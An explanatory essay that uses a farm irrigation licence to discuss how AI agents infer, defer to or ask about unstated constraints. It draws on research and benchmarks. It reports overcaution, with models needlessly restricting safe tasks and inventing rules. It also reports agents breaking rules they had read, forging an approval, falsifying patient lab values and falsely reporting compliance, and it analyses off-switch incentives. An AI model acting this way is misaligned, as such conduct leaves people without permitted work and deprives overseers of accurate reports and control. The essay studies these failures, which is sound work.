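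Suppose the farm's log contains 30 days on which pumping would have been worthwhile but the river was low, and nobody pumped. If no constraint applied and the farm was equally likely to pump or not each day, the chance of 30 days without pumping would be 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion. If the farm was not allowed to pump at low flow, the chance would be 1. The record is therefore about a billion times more probable with the constraint than without it.

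Assuming an even choice overstates the chance of 30 skipped days, because people would normally have leaned towards pumping for its benefits. If pumping was worth one extra unit of reward, the chance of skipping it would be 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, on a given day and roughly 1 in 10^17 for 30 days in a row. Assuming that the days are independent matters more, and it understates the chance. If all 30 days fell in one drought and the manager made a single decision for the whole of it, the log records only one choice, which had a 1 in 2 chance.

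A dry intake pipe could also explain the log. If the pipe sits so high in the river that it is dry at low flow, nobody could have pumped then. This explanation also gives the log a probability of 1, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish it from the legal limit.

| Explanation | Chance of 30 days without pumping | May the farm pump at low flow after fitting a longer pipe? |
|---|---|---|
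| No constraint, and each day an even choice | 1 in 1,073,741,824 | Yes |
| The licence forbids pumping at low flow | 1 | No |
| The intake pipe is dry at low flow | 1 | Yes |

Scobee and Sastry's example combines a legal limit with a physical one. A general model of a car might include speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². On one particular road, a speed limit rules out anything above 100 km/h, and the car's engine can't manage more than 4 m/s². The method treats both as constraints, which is enough to predict how the car will move. But an agent whose operator has just bought a longer pipe needs to know which kind of limit prevented pumping before. To find out, it needs either the licence or a record of a low-river day when the pipe was under water and still nobody pumped. Without either, it can use background knowledge. The algorithm gives every constraint the same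 probability in advance, but many English licences have a hands-off flow condition, so the legal explanation deserves some weight from the start.

The farm's annual cap would be harder to find. If the farm never used more than 95,000 m³ in earlier seasons, the log would look the same with or without a cap of 120,000. For the same reason, Scobee and Sastry's method missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and left when they tested it on a simulated nine-by-nine grid. Nobody heading for the goal would have gone that way even without the ban.

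Violations in the log cause the opposite problem, because the algorithm rejects any constraint that a recorded action breaks. One night of illegal pumping would rule out the correct constraint. An agent that learned from the Cambridgeshire firm's pumping would conclude that no such limit existed.

The method can also infer constraints that don't exist. Without a limit, it would forbid everything that nobody happened to do, since that always fits the record best. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by choosing when to stop adding constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the objective that penalizes larger constraint sets. Neither remedy is perfect. When Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm found the obstacle but also marked three squares of empty floor as forbidden. In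 their simulations, more recordings led to fewer false constraints.

River levels and soil moisture vary continuously, while the original method needs a finite list of states. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) gets around this by dividing a continuous system into cells and running the inference on those. On a pendulum, the inferred constraints transferred well to the continuous system. A farm has many more variables than a pendulum, and much of what its staff did was probably never logged.

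### The target itself as evidence

The operator's choice of target is also human behaviour, and an agent can consider what would explain it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt paths and grass. The engineer never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava. A better robot would infer that the engineer chose the reward with dirt and grass in mind, and that the reward is no guide to anything else.

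Their formula has the same exponential form as the one for past behaviour. The probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is how well the resulting behaviour would serve the designer's true aim in the conditions the designer expected, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible aim, given the reward the designer wrote.

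In spring, our operator probably expected an ordinary summer in which the farm would not come near its limit. In such a summer, the aims "moist soil" and "moist soil within the licence" require the same pumping, so an operator with either aim could have given the same instruction. The instruction is therefore no evidence for unlimited pumping, and an agent that began with even odds on the two aims should still have even odds after reading it. The aims require different actions only in August, when 8,000 m³ is left and the farm needs 15,000 m³.

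Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relate this to Grice. If someone says "some of the apples are red", we infer that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The inference works only because the speaker had the alternative in mind. An agent could infer something from the operator's silence about the licence if the operator had been thinking about a dry August, but nothing suggests that they were.

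The agent still has to choose an action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a cautious planner, which picks the plan whose worst result across the plausible aims is best. They tested it on simulated maps that were 5% lava, using a reward that a designer had written for maps without lava. Their robots avoided the lava much more often than robots that took the reward literally. They did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into the familiar types, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. On the farm, if the operator would mind an illegal abstraction more than a poorer crop, the cautious plan is to stop at 120,000 m³.

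This caution applies to anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids lava for this reason would also avoid a giant pot of gold. On the farm, the agent would likewise avoid the neighbour's spare water, which the operator also wasn't thinking about in spring. The researchers expected that the robot would need to ask the designer questions.

### Preferences implicit in the state of the world

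An agent without a log can still learn something from how people left the place. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a room with a fragile vase in the middle. Alice tells a robot to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it. The robot can therefore infer that it should go around the vase.

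The algorithm compares many possible sets of preferences. For each set, it adds up the probability of every past course of action that would have produced the room as the robot finds it. It then keeps the set that makes this state most probable. On our farm, a brook that still holds trout after twenty summers of irrigation suggests that earlier managers left water in it.

This method can also show that a change is welcome, which a general rule against changing things cannot do. In another simulation, a battery-powered toy train is still running and one of the two batteries is gone, so the robot infers that Alice wants the train to run and is happy to use up batteries. Shah and colleagues programmed other robots to avoid side effects. Those robots treated the use of a battery as damage, and they let the train stop when nobody had told them to keep it going.

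The method fails where people had no reason to go. Shah and colleagues moved the vase to a far corner, away from Alice's route but on the robot's. The intact vase was then no evidence of what Alice wanted, and the robot broke it. An equivalent on the farm would be a second pump on a stretch of the brook where nobody has pumped before. The fish there survived because no one pumped, so their survival doesn't show whether earlier managers would have protected them.

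These simulations were small, and the researchers had to give the algorithm an exact model of the environment and a list of relevant features. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned models and taught a simulated robot a particular skill from a single snapshot. Inferring a constraint from the condition of a riverbank is much harder. A damaged river would also mislead the agent, because the method assumes that people arranged the world as they wanted it. The agent would infer the wishes of whoever was there before, even if those people may have been breaking the law.

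### How often phone agents find it

A language-model agent relies on the request, the surroundings and what it learned in training instead of running these algorithms, so researchers have to measure how well that works.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone-automation scenarios. Another language model simulates the phone, following a file of rules that the agent can't see. In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch on mono audio so that both people hear everything, centre a balance setting that favours one ear, and restart the podcast, because changing to mono pauses it.

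An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios, although it met an average of 72.7% of the requirements. The researchers examined 156 partial failures and found that some agents acted without first checking the calendar or the current settings, even though the information they needed was available. Agents also turned on the main feature but missed the settings it depended on, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary.

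The 48.3% success rate applies to deliberately difficult scenarios, not everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter made scenarios harder until a strong model failed, then kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The scenarios are therefore solvable, but this selection removed the ordinary requests that agents handle without trouble. The agents also could not ask the user questions, which would have been the most natural response to some of these requests.

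The scores have not risen steadily since. On the Labelbox leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 53.2%, while its successor, Opus 4.7, has 45.9% and GPT-5.4 Pro has 43.9%. Each score has a margin of error of almost seven points, so the order of these models could be partly luck. The board has no results for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### How often robots find it

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPOC*, tested ten models with and without the safety rules in their instructions. They used 25 tasks in a simulated home, five for each of five hazards: fire, running water, injury, damage to objects and contaminated food. The robot had one arm and had to search for things it couldn't see. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini completed 24% of the tasks safely with the rules and none without them. Only o4-mini scored above zero without the rules, at 1.3%.

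These results probably exaggerate the problem. The models were small or old, and many could hardly do the tasks. Even with the rules, GPT-5 mini achieved only 39% of the intermediate goals. Some rules also set a precise deadline, such as closing the tap within three steps. A sensible agent would know to close the tap, but not how quickly the test required it.

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 243 household tasks, with an average of 12 hazards per scene, such as a metal spoon in the microwave or a potato past its date. The models received a full written description of the scene, so they didn't have to search. Without safety guidance, Gemini 3 Pro produced a safe and successful plan for 35.8% of the tasks. Written guidelines raised this to 67.5%. Adding examples of safe plans and an instruction for the model to review its own plan raised it to 78.2%.

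| Study and model | Safe and successful without the rules | With written rules or guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 0% | 24% |
| Kim and colleagues, o4-mini | 1.3% | 28% |
| Farag and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 25.1% | 43.2% |
| Farag and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9% | 44.9% |
| Farag and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8% | 67.5% |

GPT-5 mini appears in both studies, and its score without the rules rises from 0% to 25.1% when it gets a complete description of the scene and simpler actions. Gemini 3 Pro scores low even though it can recognize the hazards. When Farag and colleagues showed it one action at a time and asked whether the action was safe, it identified 99.2% of the unsafe ones. But it often fails to apply this knowledge, such as that metal doesn't belong in a microwave, when it is planning twenty steps towards a meal.

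The newest models miss few hazards when the test asks about them. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, showed models computer-generated images of robots at work, either singly or in sequence. For each task, the model chose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question or proceeding with safeguards. When the situation called for a safety measure, Claude Opus 5.5 proceeded without one in 4.6% of single-image cases and 3.4% of sequences. GPT-6 Astra did so in 6.5% and 7.0%. Both models did much worse at the whole decision, which also required identifying the right risk and proposing a workable next step. Opus 5.5 managed this in 56.1% of single-image cases and 61.5% of sequences.

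The format makes hazards easier to spot, because a model asked to choose between proceeding, refusing and adding safeguards can guess that something may be wrong. An agent told to keep the soil moist gets no such hint. The hazards in these tests are also visible, like a blade pointing at somebody, whereas a pump looks the same before and after the farm reaches its annual limit. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that safety tests for robots are still mostly run in household simulators. Those tests can't show how often an agent would open the folder and read an abstraction licence.

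### Hidden requirements in software

In software tests, *AM-Bench* (2026) removed or blurred different parts of agents' tasks. The share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goals were unclear, but by only 2.1 when the constraints were unclear. A missing constraint is therefore harder to notice than a missing goal, because the agent carries on working instead of getting stuck. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents completed the task but breached the constraints in 77.5% of runs, and breached them without completing the task in another 17.8%.

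In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) took 49 programming problems, deleted some of the requirements from each description, and used hidden tests to check for each deleted requirement. Each model wrote five solutions per problem. Of the solutions that passed the visible test, 54.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke at least one deleted requirement, averaged over the problems.

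On 45 of 47 problems, either all of Sonnet's valid solutions met the hidden requirements or none did, and the same was true of GPT-4.1 on 42 of 46. If each solution were a coin toss, all five would agree on only about one problem in 16. Running the same model again, or taking a majority vote, would therefore seldom catch a requirement that the model had missed.

One of the problems asked for the unique elements of a list, with a hidden requirement to sort them. Every valid solution from both models failed. Another asked for the prime factors of a number, with the same hidden requirement, and every solution passed. The models had not inferred the requirement there either, but the usual method produces the factors in ascending order. Similarly, an irrigation agent that has never read its water licence will keep to it in a wet year, because the crops need little irrigation.

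Some of the hidden requirements were impossible to guess, even for a careful reader. One problem asked for a program that swaps capital and small letters, and the deleted requirement was to reverse any text with no letters in it. One person decided what each problem's author "intended", so the violation rates partly measure how unusual those decisions were. It is much fairer to expect an agent to find an abstraction licence, since that is a public, documented requirement.

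### Constraints that do not exist

Agents also infer limits that nobody set. In the test by Cui and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 needlessly restricted 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks and 42.1% of the safe sequences. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 41.7% and 26.3%. Safety training can make this worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 40,000 safety examples. In the sequences, the share of hazards it missed fell from 75% to zero, but the share of safe tasks it restricted rose from 10.5% to 71.9%.

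Gemini 3 Pro shows a similar bias in the single-action test by Farag and colleagues, where it caught nearly every unsafe action but also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. A model can catch most hazards without being this cautious. The open model Qwen3-32B caught 91.8% of the unsafe actions and rejected only 6.6% of the safe ones, although it planned whole tasks much less safely than Gemini did.

Models sometimes invent a rule by borrowing it from a similar situation. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) examined language models that review an agent's past failures and add safeguards to its software. In 15 of 60 runs of a task that resembled a board game, the model added a safeguard against repeating a position or moving to an occupied square. Many board games have such rules, but this task did not. The researchers then planted other equally noticeable patterns in the record, such as moves that all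 fell in one column, and the model invented no rule in 180 runs. It invented rules only when the pattern resembled one it knew from real games. An irrigation agent could similarly borrow a ban on daytime watering from gardening advice, particularly if the farm's log happened to show pumping only at night.

Adding one sentence that ruled out unstated rules reduced the inventions from 15 in 60 to none. That works for a game with a complete rulebook, but a farm operator can't truthfully tell the agent that no other rules apply, because the licence also applies.

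An invented rule can also lead an agent to false beliefs. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that had to scrap some circuit boards with condensation damage. It decided that boards with water damage must be kept in a fridge and searched the stock system for a fridge that didn't exist. When it found nothing, it concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, but they were in the warehouse with everything else.

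Agents that run for weeks also risk inventing constraints in the notes they write to themselves. The simulated wheat agent of Kaushik and colleagues wrote such notes every day. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studied agents' summaries of long histories and found restrictions that nothing in the history supported. In the data the researchers had held back for checking, most of these restrictions appeared after the system had rejected one of the agent's requests. For example, if a controller refused a pump command on 3 August because of a blocked filter, the agent might write in the next day's notes that the farm is not allowed to pump in August.

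It is less clear how much harm such notes do. The researchers replaced the unsupported sentences with neutral ones and ran the agents again from the same point. With each version of the notes, the agents asked for confirmation in 125 of 148 runs.

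## Deference: carrying out the target as given

A deferring agent can find the licence, work out correctly that holding the moisture target will take the farm past 120,000 m³, and pump the water anyway. It leaves the operator to deal with any conflict with the licence.

### Pumping silently and pumping with a warning

If harvest is 30 days away, the remaining 15,000 m³ comes to 500 m³ a day. The farm uses up its licensed volume on the evening of 25 August, and the agent pumps for another 14 days. If the agent complies silently, it reports only that the soil is at the target, which is true. The operator may not learn of the extra 7,000 m³ until somebody adds up the year's meter readings.

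An agent that complies but warns the operator pumps the same amount of water but sends a message first. On 10 August it tells the operator that the licence in the folder allows 120,000 m³, that the farm will reach this limit in about two weeks, and that pumping will continue unless the operator objects. Unlike an agent seeking clarification, it doesn't wait for an answer. The operator has time to lower the target or ask the Environment Agency for permission to take more water, and can ignore the message if they have already bought extra water from the neighbour.

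The warning helps only if it arrives early and somebody reads it. On 26 August it would only report a breach that had already happened, and it would not help the river if it sat in an inbox that nobody opens during harvest. An operator who had read it would also struggle to claim in court, as the Cambridgeshire firm's representative did, that they had misunderstood the licence.

### Reasons to leave the decision to the operator

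The operator may know something the agent doesn't. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that even a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted could choose disastrously if it lacked a fact the person had. On the farm, the operator might have bought the neighbour's water, and an agent that defers would then act correctly without being told about the purchase. But the agent may also know things the operator doesn't, such as the running total, and the operator will learn them only if the agent gives a warning.

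Deference also keeps responsibility with a person. The operator holds the licence, answers to the Environment Agency and can judge whether watering a dry field is worth a dispute with the regulator. This argument is much weaker when the agent complies silently, because an operator who doesn't know that the farm is about to exceed its licence hasn't chosen to exceed it.

A deferring agent is also predictable. If it runs the pump whenever the soil is dry, the operator knows that nobody else is checking the licence and can put an execution gate on the pump at 120,000 m³. If an agent sometimes stops the pump on its own, the operator may come to rely on it and then discover that it read the annual volume but missed the hands-off flow condition.

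The last argument for deference is that agents running the same model can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 400 farms use a model that wrongly counts the licence year from January instead of April. All 400 could lose water they are entitled to in the same dry summer, whereas 400 human managers would make different mistakes at different times. Haing and colleagues' programming tests suggest that this worry is realistic, since repeated runs of one model usually missed the same hidden requirement. But deference can also repeat a mistake across every farm. If each farm exceeded its licence by 7,000 m³, together they would take 2.8 million m³ too much. The scale argument therefore favours deference only where stopping by mistake would do more damage than pumping by mistake.

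### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine has reason to let a person overrule it. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for them.

On the farm, the action is pumping the last 7,000 m³. Suppose pumping gains the operator 25 points if they bought the neighbour's water, because it saves the crop, and loses them 15 if they didn't, because they would end up in court. The agent thinks the two cases are equally likely.

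| What the agent does | Operator bought water | Operator did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps at once | 25 | −15 | 5 |
| Stops for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes pumping, and the operator decides correctly | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |

Waiting for the operator is worth 7.5 points more than the next best choice. In general, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the person, π(U) is the probability that the person allows it, and E is the average over what the agent believes. If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the agent thinks that the action could turn out either way.

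Human mistakes reduce the gain from waiting. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability q, waiting is worth 12.5 − 20q points, so it still beats pumping at once unless the operator is wrong more than 37.5% of the time. If the agent is 95% sure about the water purchase, pumping at once is worth 23 points and waiting at most 23.75, so an operator who errs in about 3% of answers cancels the gain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the general result: a robot that is too certain of what a person wants, and knows the person to be irrational, has less incentive to let them switch it off. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

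The game supports letting the operator decide, which an agent doesn't do if it pumps without saying anything. That agent gets the payoff in the first row of the table and gives up the 7.5 points. Sending a warning falls between silent pumping and yielding to the operator, because the agent pumps if nobody replies. A warning is worth 9.5 points if there is a 60% chance that the operator reads it in time and decides correctly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to an agent that repeatedly chooses between acting alone and asking, which resembles a season of irrigation more closely than a single decision does.

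The points measure only what matters to the operator. If the operator doesn't mind breaking the law, pumping has a positive value in both columns, so the game's solution is to pump. Law-following AI is meant to address this problem.

### When an obedient agent does better

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive a new order from a person at every step. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes makes mistakes. One robot always obeys. The other uses past orders to estimate what the person cares about, then does whatever scores best on that estimate, even if the latest order was different.

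A robot that acts on a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as an obedient robot, and does better unless the person always gives the best possible order, because the obedient robot repeats every mistake the person makes. This advantage is no longer guaranteed if the model leaves out something the person cares about, because the robot then treats good orders as mistakes.

Suppose our operator sends a daily order, "pump" or "don't pump", for 100 days. Ten are slips that cost £100 each if carried out. An agent with a complete model of the operator's aims corrects all ten. A second agent's model includes soil moisture and electricity prices but not the river level. It also corrects the ten slips, but it overrides 15 sensible orders not to pump when the river is low, and each override costs the operator £300.

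| Agent | Slips corrected | Good orders overridden | Result compared with obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Infers, with the river in its model | 10 | 0 | +£1,000 |
| Infers, without the river in its model | 10 | 15 | −£3,500 |

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations in which the robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten numerical features. A robot that could see too few of the features sometimes did worse than an obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features still did better than the obedient one, and it obeyed more often than a robot with exactly the right features. They therefore recommend erring towards too many features. For a farm, this means including river levels, licences and water trades, even if they don't matter in most seasons.

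They also suggest a way to test whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. After each one, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. With the right features it nearly always would, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something. In that case, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing and equally well when none were missing.

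Milli and colleagues advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order but should err on the side of obedience for now. How far this applies to the farm depends on how recent the order is. In their model, the person sees the current situation before giving an order, so the order can contain information that the robot lacks. A message on 12 August that reads "carry on, we bought 7,000 m³ from next door" deserves the obedience they recommend. The spring instruction deserves less, because the operator gave it before anyone knew about the drought. Their simulations also used random numbers in place of real people and assumed that the person and the robot want the same thing, so they leave out third parties such as a downstream neighbour.

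### Agents that read the rule and break it

An agent can carry out its target as given even if nobody chose deference. Many breaches happen because the agent doesn't notice a constraint, but in several recent tests agents broke rules they had been shown.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these to the running case. It tested 12 open models in simulated organisations, including a retailer, a health system and a university, on 97 tasks that an agent could not finish without breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a signature. In one version, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. In another, the user stated the same rule in the instruction. The user had left and nobody could give approval, so the right course was to do part of the task, stop and report.

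| Where the rule appears | Runs that broke it | Runs that broke it when told to keep going until done |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Among agents that were told to keep going and broke the document's rule, 98.3% did so after its text had appeared on their screen. In a sample of these runs, 89% of the agents had written the rule down in their reasoning before acting, and the most common reason for overriding it was the user's goal. An operator who copies "stay within 120,000 m³ a year" from the PDF into the instructions would therefore probably get much better compliance than one who leaves it in the PDF. The phrase "until harvest" may also act as a milder form of the order to keep going.

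These agents also did not warn the operator when they carried out the instruction. Lee and colleagues examined the final reports from a sample of runs in which the agent broke the rule only when told to keep going. Gemma 4 26B, a Google model, falsely reported that it had followed the rule in 12 of 20 runs. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B needed a finance chief's signature on a regulatory return, so it recorded an approval that nobody had given and submitted the return. On the farm, the equivalent would be a false log entry that the operator had confirmed the water purchase by telephone.

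With the order to keep going, the rate for document rules varied by model, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The study included no proprietary models, so it can't show how the strongest agents would behave.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested proprietary models in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, and have since updated the test with newer ones. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a performance target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The model Minimax M2.7 called the other 25 patients' laboratory results "data entry errors", without evidence, and replaced them with values that qualified. An irrigation agent could likewise overwrite a meter reading to meet its target.

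Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Newer models were not reliably better, and OpenAI's rate rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues also wrote two versions of each scenario, one ordering the agent to reach the target figure and one saying only that a good figure mattered. The softer wording did not reliably prevent violations. In 50 pairs only the order led to a violation, but in 30 only the softer wording did.

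When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, most recognised most of their violations as unethical, including Grok 4.20, which judged 46 of its 49 unethical. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between judgement and action in a more serious setting in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute. An Anthropic model often went on acting in ways that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people, and models from other companies gave similar results. An operator who asks the agent in spring whether it would ever break the licence may therefore get a sincere-sounding "no" that is a poor guide to what the agent will do in August.

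### Small fines, deadlines and contradictory orders

Small changes in wording can determine whether an agent follows a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and recommend a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest offer was $2,800, but the assistant's instructions included a state regulation requiring a supplier with an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200.

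Gemini 3 Flash recommended a certified supplier in every run when it was told only that the regulation required one. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it did so in only 34% of runs. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, the rate returned to 100%. The $2,400 fine equals the saving from breaking the rule, so even a company certain to be caught would lose nothing. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children later after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

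Gemini was the extreme case; nine of the 12 models still complied in at least 84% of runs when the fine was small. Deadlines had a much broader effect. When the instructions described the regulation in neutral terms, mentioned the small fine and included an employee's plea that the task was urgent, no model complied in more than 9% of runs. When the instructions also ordered the models to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100% compliance. An irrigation agent with a drying crop faces similar time pressure all summer.

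Of the 6,743 recommendations that broke the rule, 94.5% mentioned it, so someone who read the assistant's explanation would normally have found out about the violation. That is closer to complying while giving a warning than the false reports in Lee and colleagues' tests were, although the assistant only recommended a supplier and left the purchase to someone else.

Giving models the text of the law only partly stops them from carrying out unlawful instructions. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) describes LARA, a test that gives a model the email, customer records and telephone of a simulated European business. Its ten scenarios contain instructions that would break EU data protection or AI law if followed. In one, an executive tells the assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. The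 models complied with the law in 31% of runs on average. The foundation then told them which country they were in, ordered them to follow EU law, and supplied the relevant articles and examples of the breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

A reader objected in the comments that the scenarios instruct the agent to do the illegal thing, so the title wrongly suggests that agents broke the law on their own initiative. Another replied that such contradictions are realistic, since a legal department may write one part of the prompt and a marketing department another. Both points are fair. LARA measures which of two conflicting orders agents follow, and they usually followed a specific request over a general duty. The result is relevant to an operator who says "ignore the licence" to an agent whose supplier has told it to obey the law. It is weak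 evidence about our operator, who never asked for anything illegal.

### How training produces deference

Developers train some deference into models deliberately, through an instruction hierarchy like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four ranks (system, developer, user and then tool output, which includes any file that the agent opens) and define the hierarchy as a procedure. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the i-th source, then:

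Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none is.

The model follows a lower-ranked source only to the extent that it doesn't conflict with higher-ranked ones. On the farm, the operator's target ranks above the PDF. Every plan that holds the target until harvest requires pumping 15,000 m³ and violates the sentence in the licence, so an agent that treated the PDF as just another instruction would disregard it and pump.

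If a rule to obey the law is at the top of the ranking, the agent instead starts by discarding every plan that exceeds 120,000 m³. None of the remaining plans meets the target, so the procedure, taken literally, would then ignore it. A sensible agent would still meet the target until the licensed water ran out.

Guo and colleagues trained a model to follow the hierarchy using reinforcement learning, with a second model as an attacker. The attacker writes a low-ranking message meant to make the first model break a high-ranking instruction, tests the message, and revises it. A short program checks whether the first model followed the high-ranking instruction, and the model is rewarded if it did. This raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, in which the model reasons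 about how its instructions relate to one another before carrying out the task.

Such training protects a farm from a forged drought notice, but it might also teach a model to give too little weight to genuine rules in documents. That could explain the gap that Lee and colleagues found between documents and users' instructions, though they did not compare training methods. Four ranks are also too few for many workplaces. A farm may have a regulator, a licence holder, a manager and a contractor, each with different powers over the pump. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes numbering as many levels as a case needs, but current models behave differently depending on the exact numbers, even when the order stays the same.

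Preference training encourages deference less deliberately. People compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who sees "soil moisture is at the target" beside "I stopped pumping on 25 August" will probably prefer the first, unless they have read the licence in the folder. Developers also train models to be safe and law-abiding, and Okamoto and colleagues suggest that many of the failures they saw occur because this aim competes with the aim of producing responses people prefer.

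Rewards for finished tasks give an agent the strongest incentive to carry out the target as given. An irrigation agent might be trained on 100 simulated seasons. In 60 of them the farm can hold the moisture target within its licence, and in the other 40 it can't. The agent earns 1 point for holding the target until harvest and nothing otherwise.

| What the agent does | 60 wetter seasons | 40 dry seasons | Average reward |
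|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the licence and stops at the cap | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reads the licence and pumps on | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Never opens the licence | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Reinforcement learning on this reward steadily removes the agent's habit of stopping and gives it no reason to open the folder. If reading the folder takes time and the reward favours speed, the agent learns not to read it. Lee and colleagues cite an OpenAI incident report in which agents trained for persistence rarely gave up and increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve.

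A penalty for exceeding the licence helps only if it is large enough and the training software detects the breach. If the software detects one breach in five, continuing to pump in a dry season earns 1 − c/5 points on average, where c is the penalty, so stopping scores higher only when c is above 5. Anyone who later doubles the reward for a good crop must double the penalty too. Li and colleagues instead recommend training agents to treat legal and safety requirements as hard constraints on the available strategies.

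They also recommend including cases where a constraint and a target conflict, and rewarding the agent for respecting the constraint. An agent trained only on such cases would learn to stop whenever it saw a licence. Guo and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password labelled as not confidential in the instructions, and counting refusal as failure. In the farm version, the folder would contain a valid record of the neighbour's water in half of the dry seasons, and an agent that stopped at 120,000 m³ in those seasons would earn nothing.

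## Clarification: asking the operator before acting

An agent that seeks clarification asks the operator about the cap of 120,000 m³ and leaves the disputed 7,000 m³ in the river until it has an answer.

### From a doubt to an answer

Suppose the folder also contains a July email in which the operator and a neighbour agree a price for 7,000 m³ of spare water. Nothing in the folder shows whether the Environment Agency approved the trade, so the agent can't tell whether the farm's limit is still 120,000 m³ or has risen to 127,000 m³.

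The agent first checks whether the doubt affects what it will do. If the forecast were for two wet weeks and the farm would finish the season at 118,000 m³, both limits would allow the same pumping, and the agent would have no reason to ask the operator.

If the doubt does matter, the agent should ask a specific question that the operator can answer. Almost any operator with a dry field will say yes to "Should I keep irrigating?" The agent should instead state the volume in the licence and the date the farm will reach it, then ask whether the trade went through and where the approval is. It should also say that it will shut the valve on the evening of 25 August if it gets no reply.

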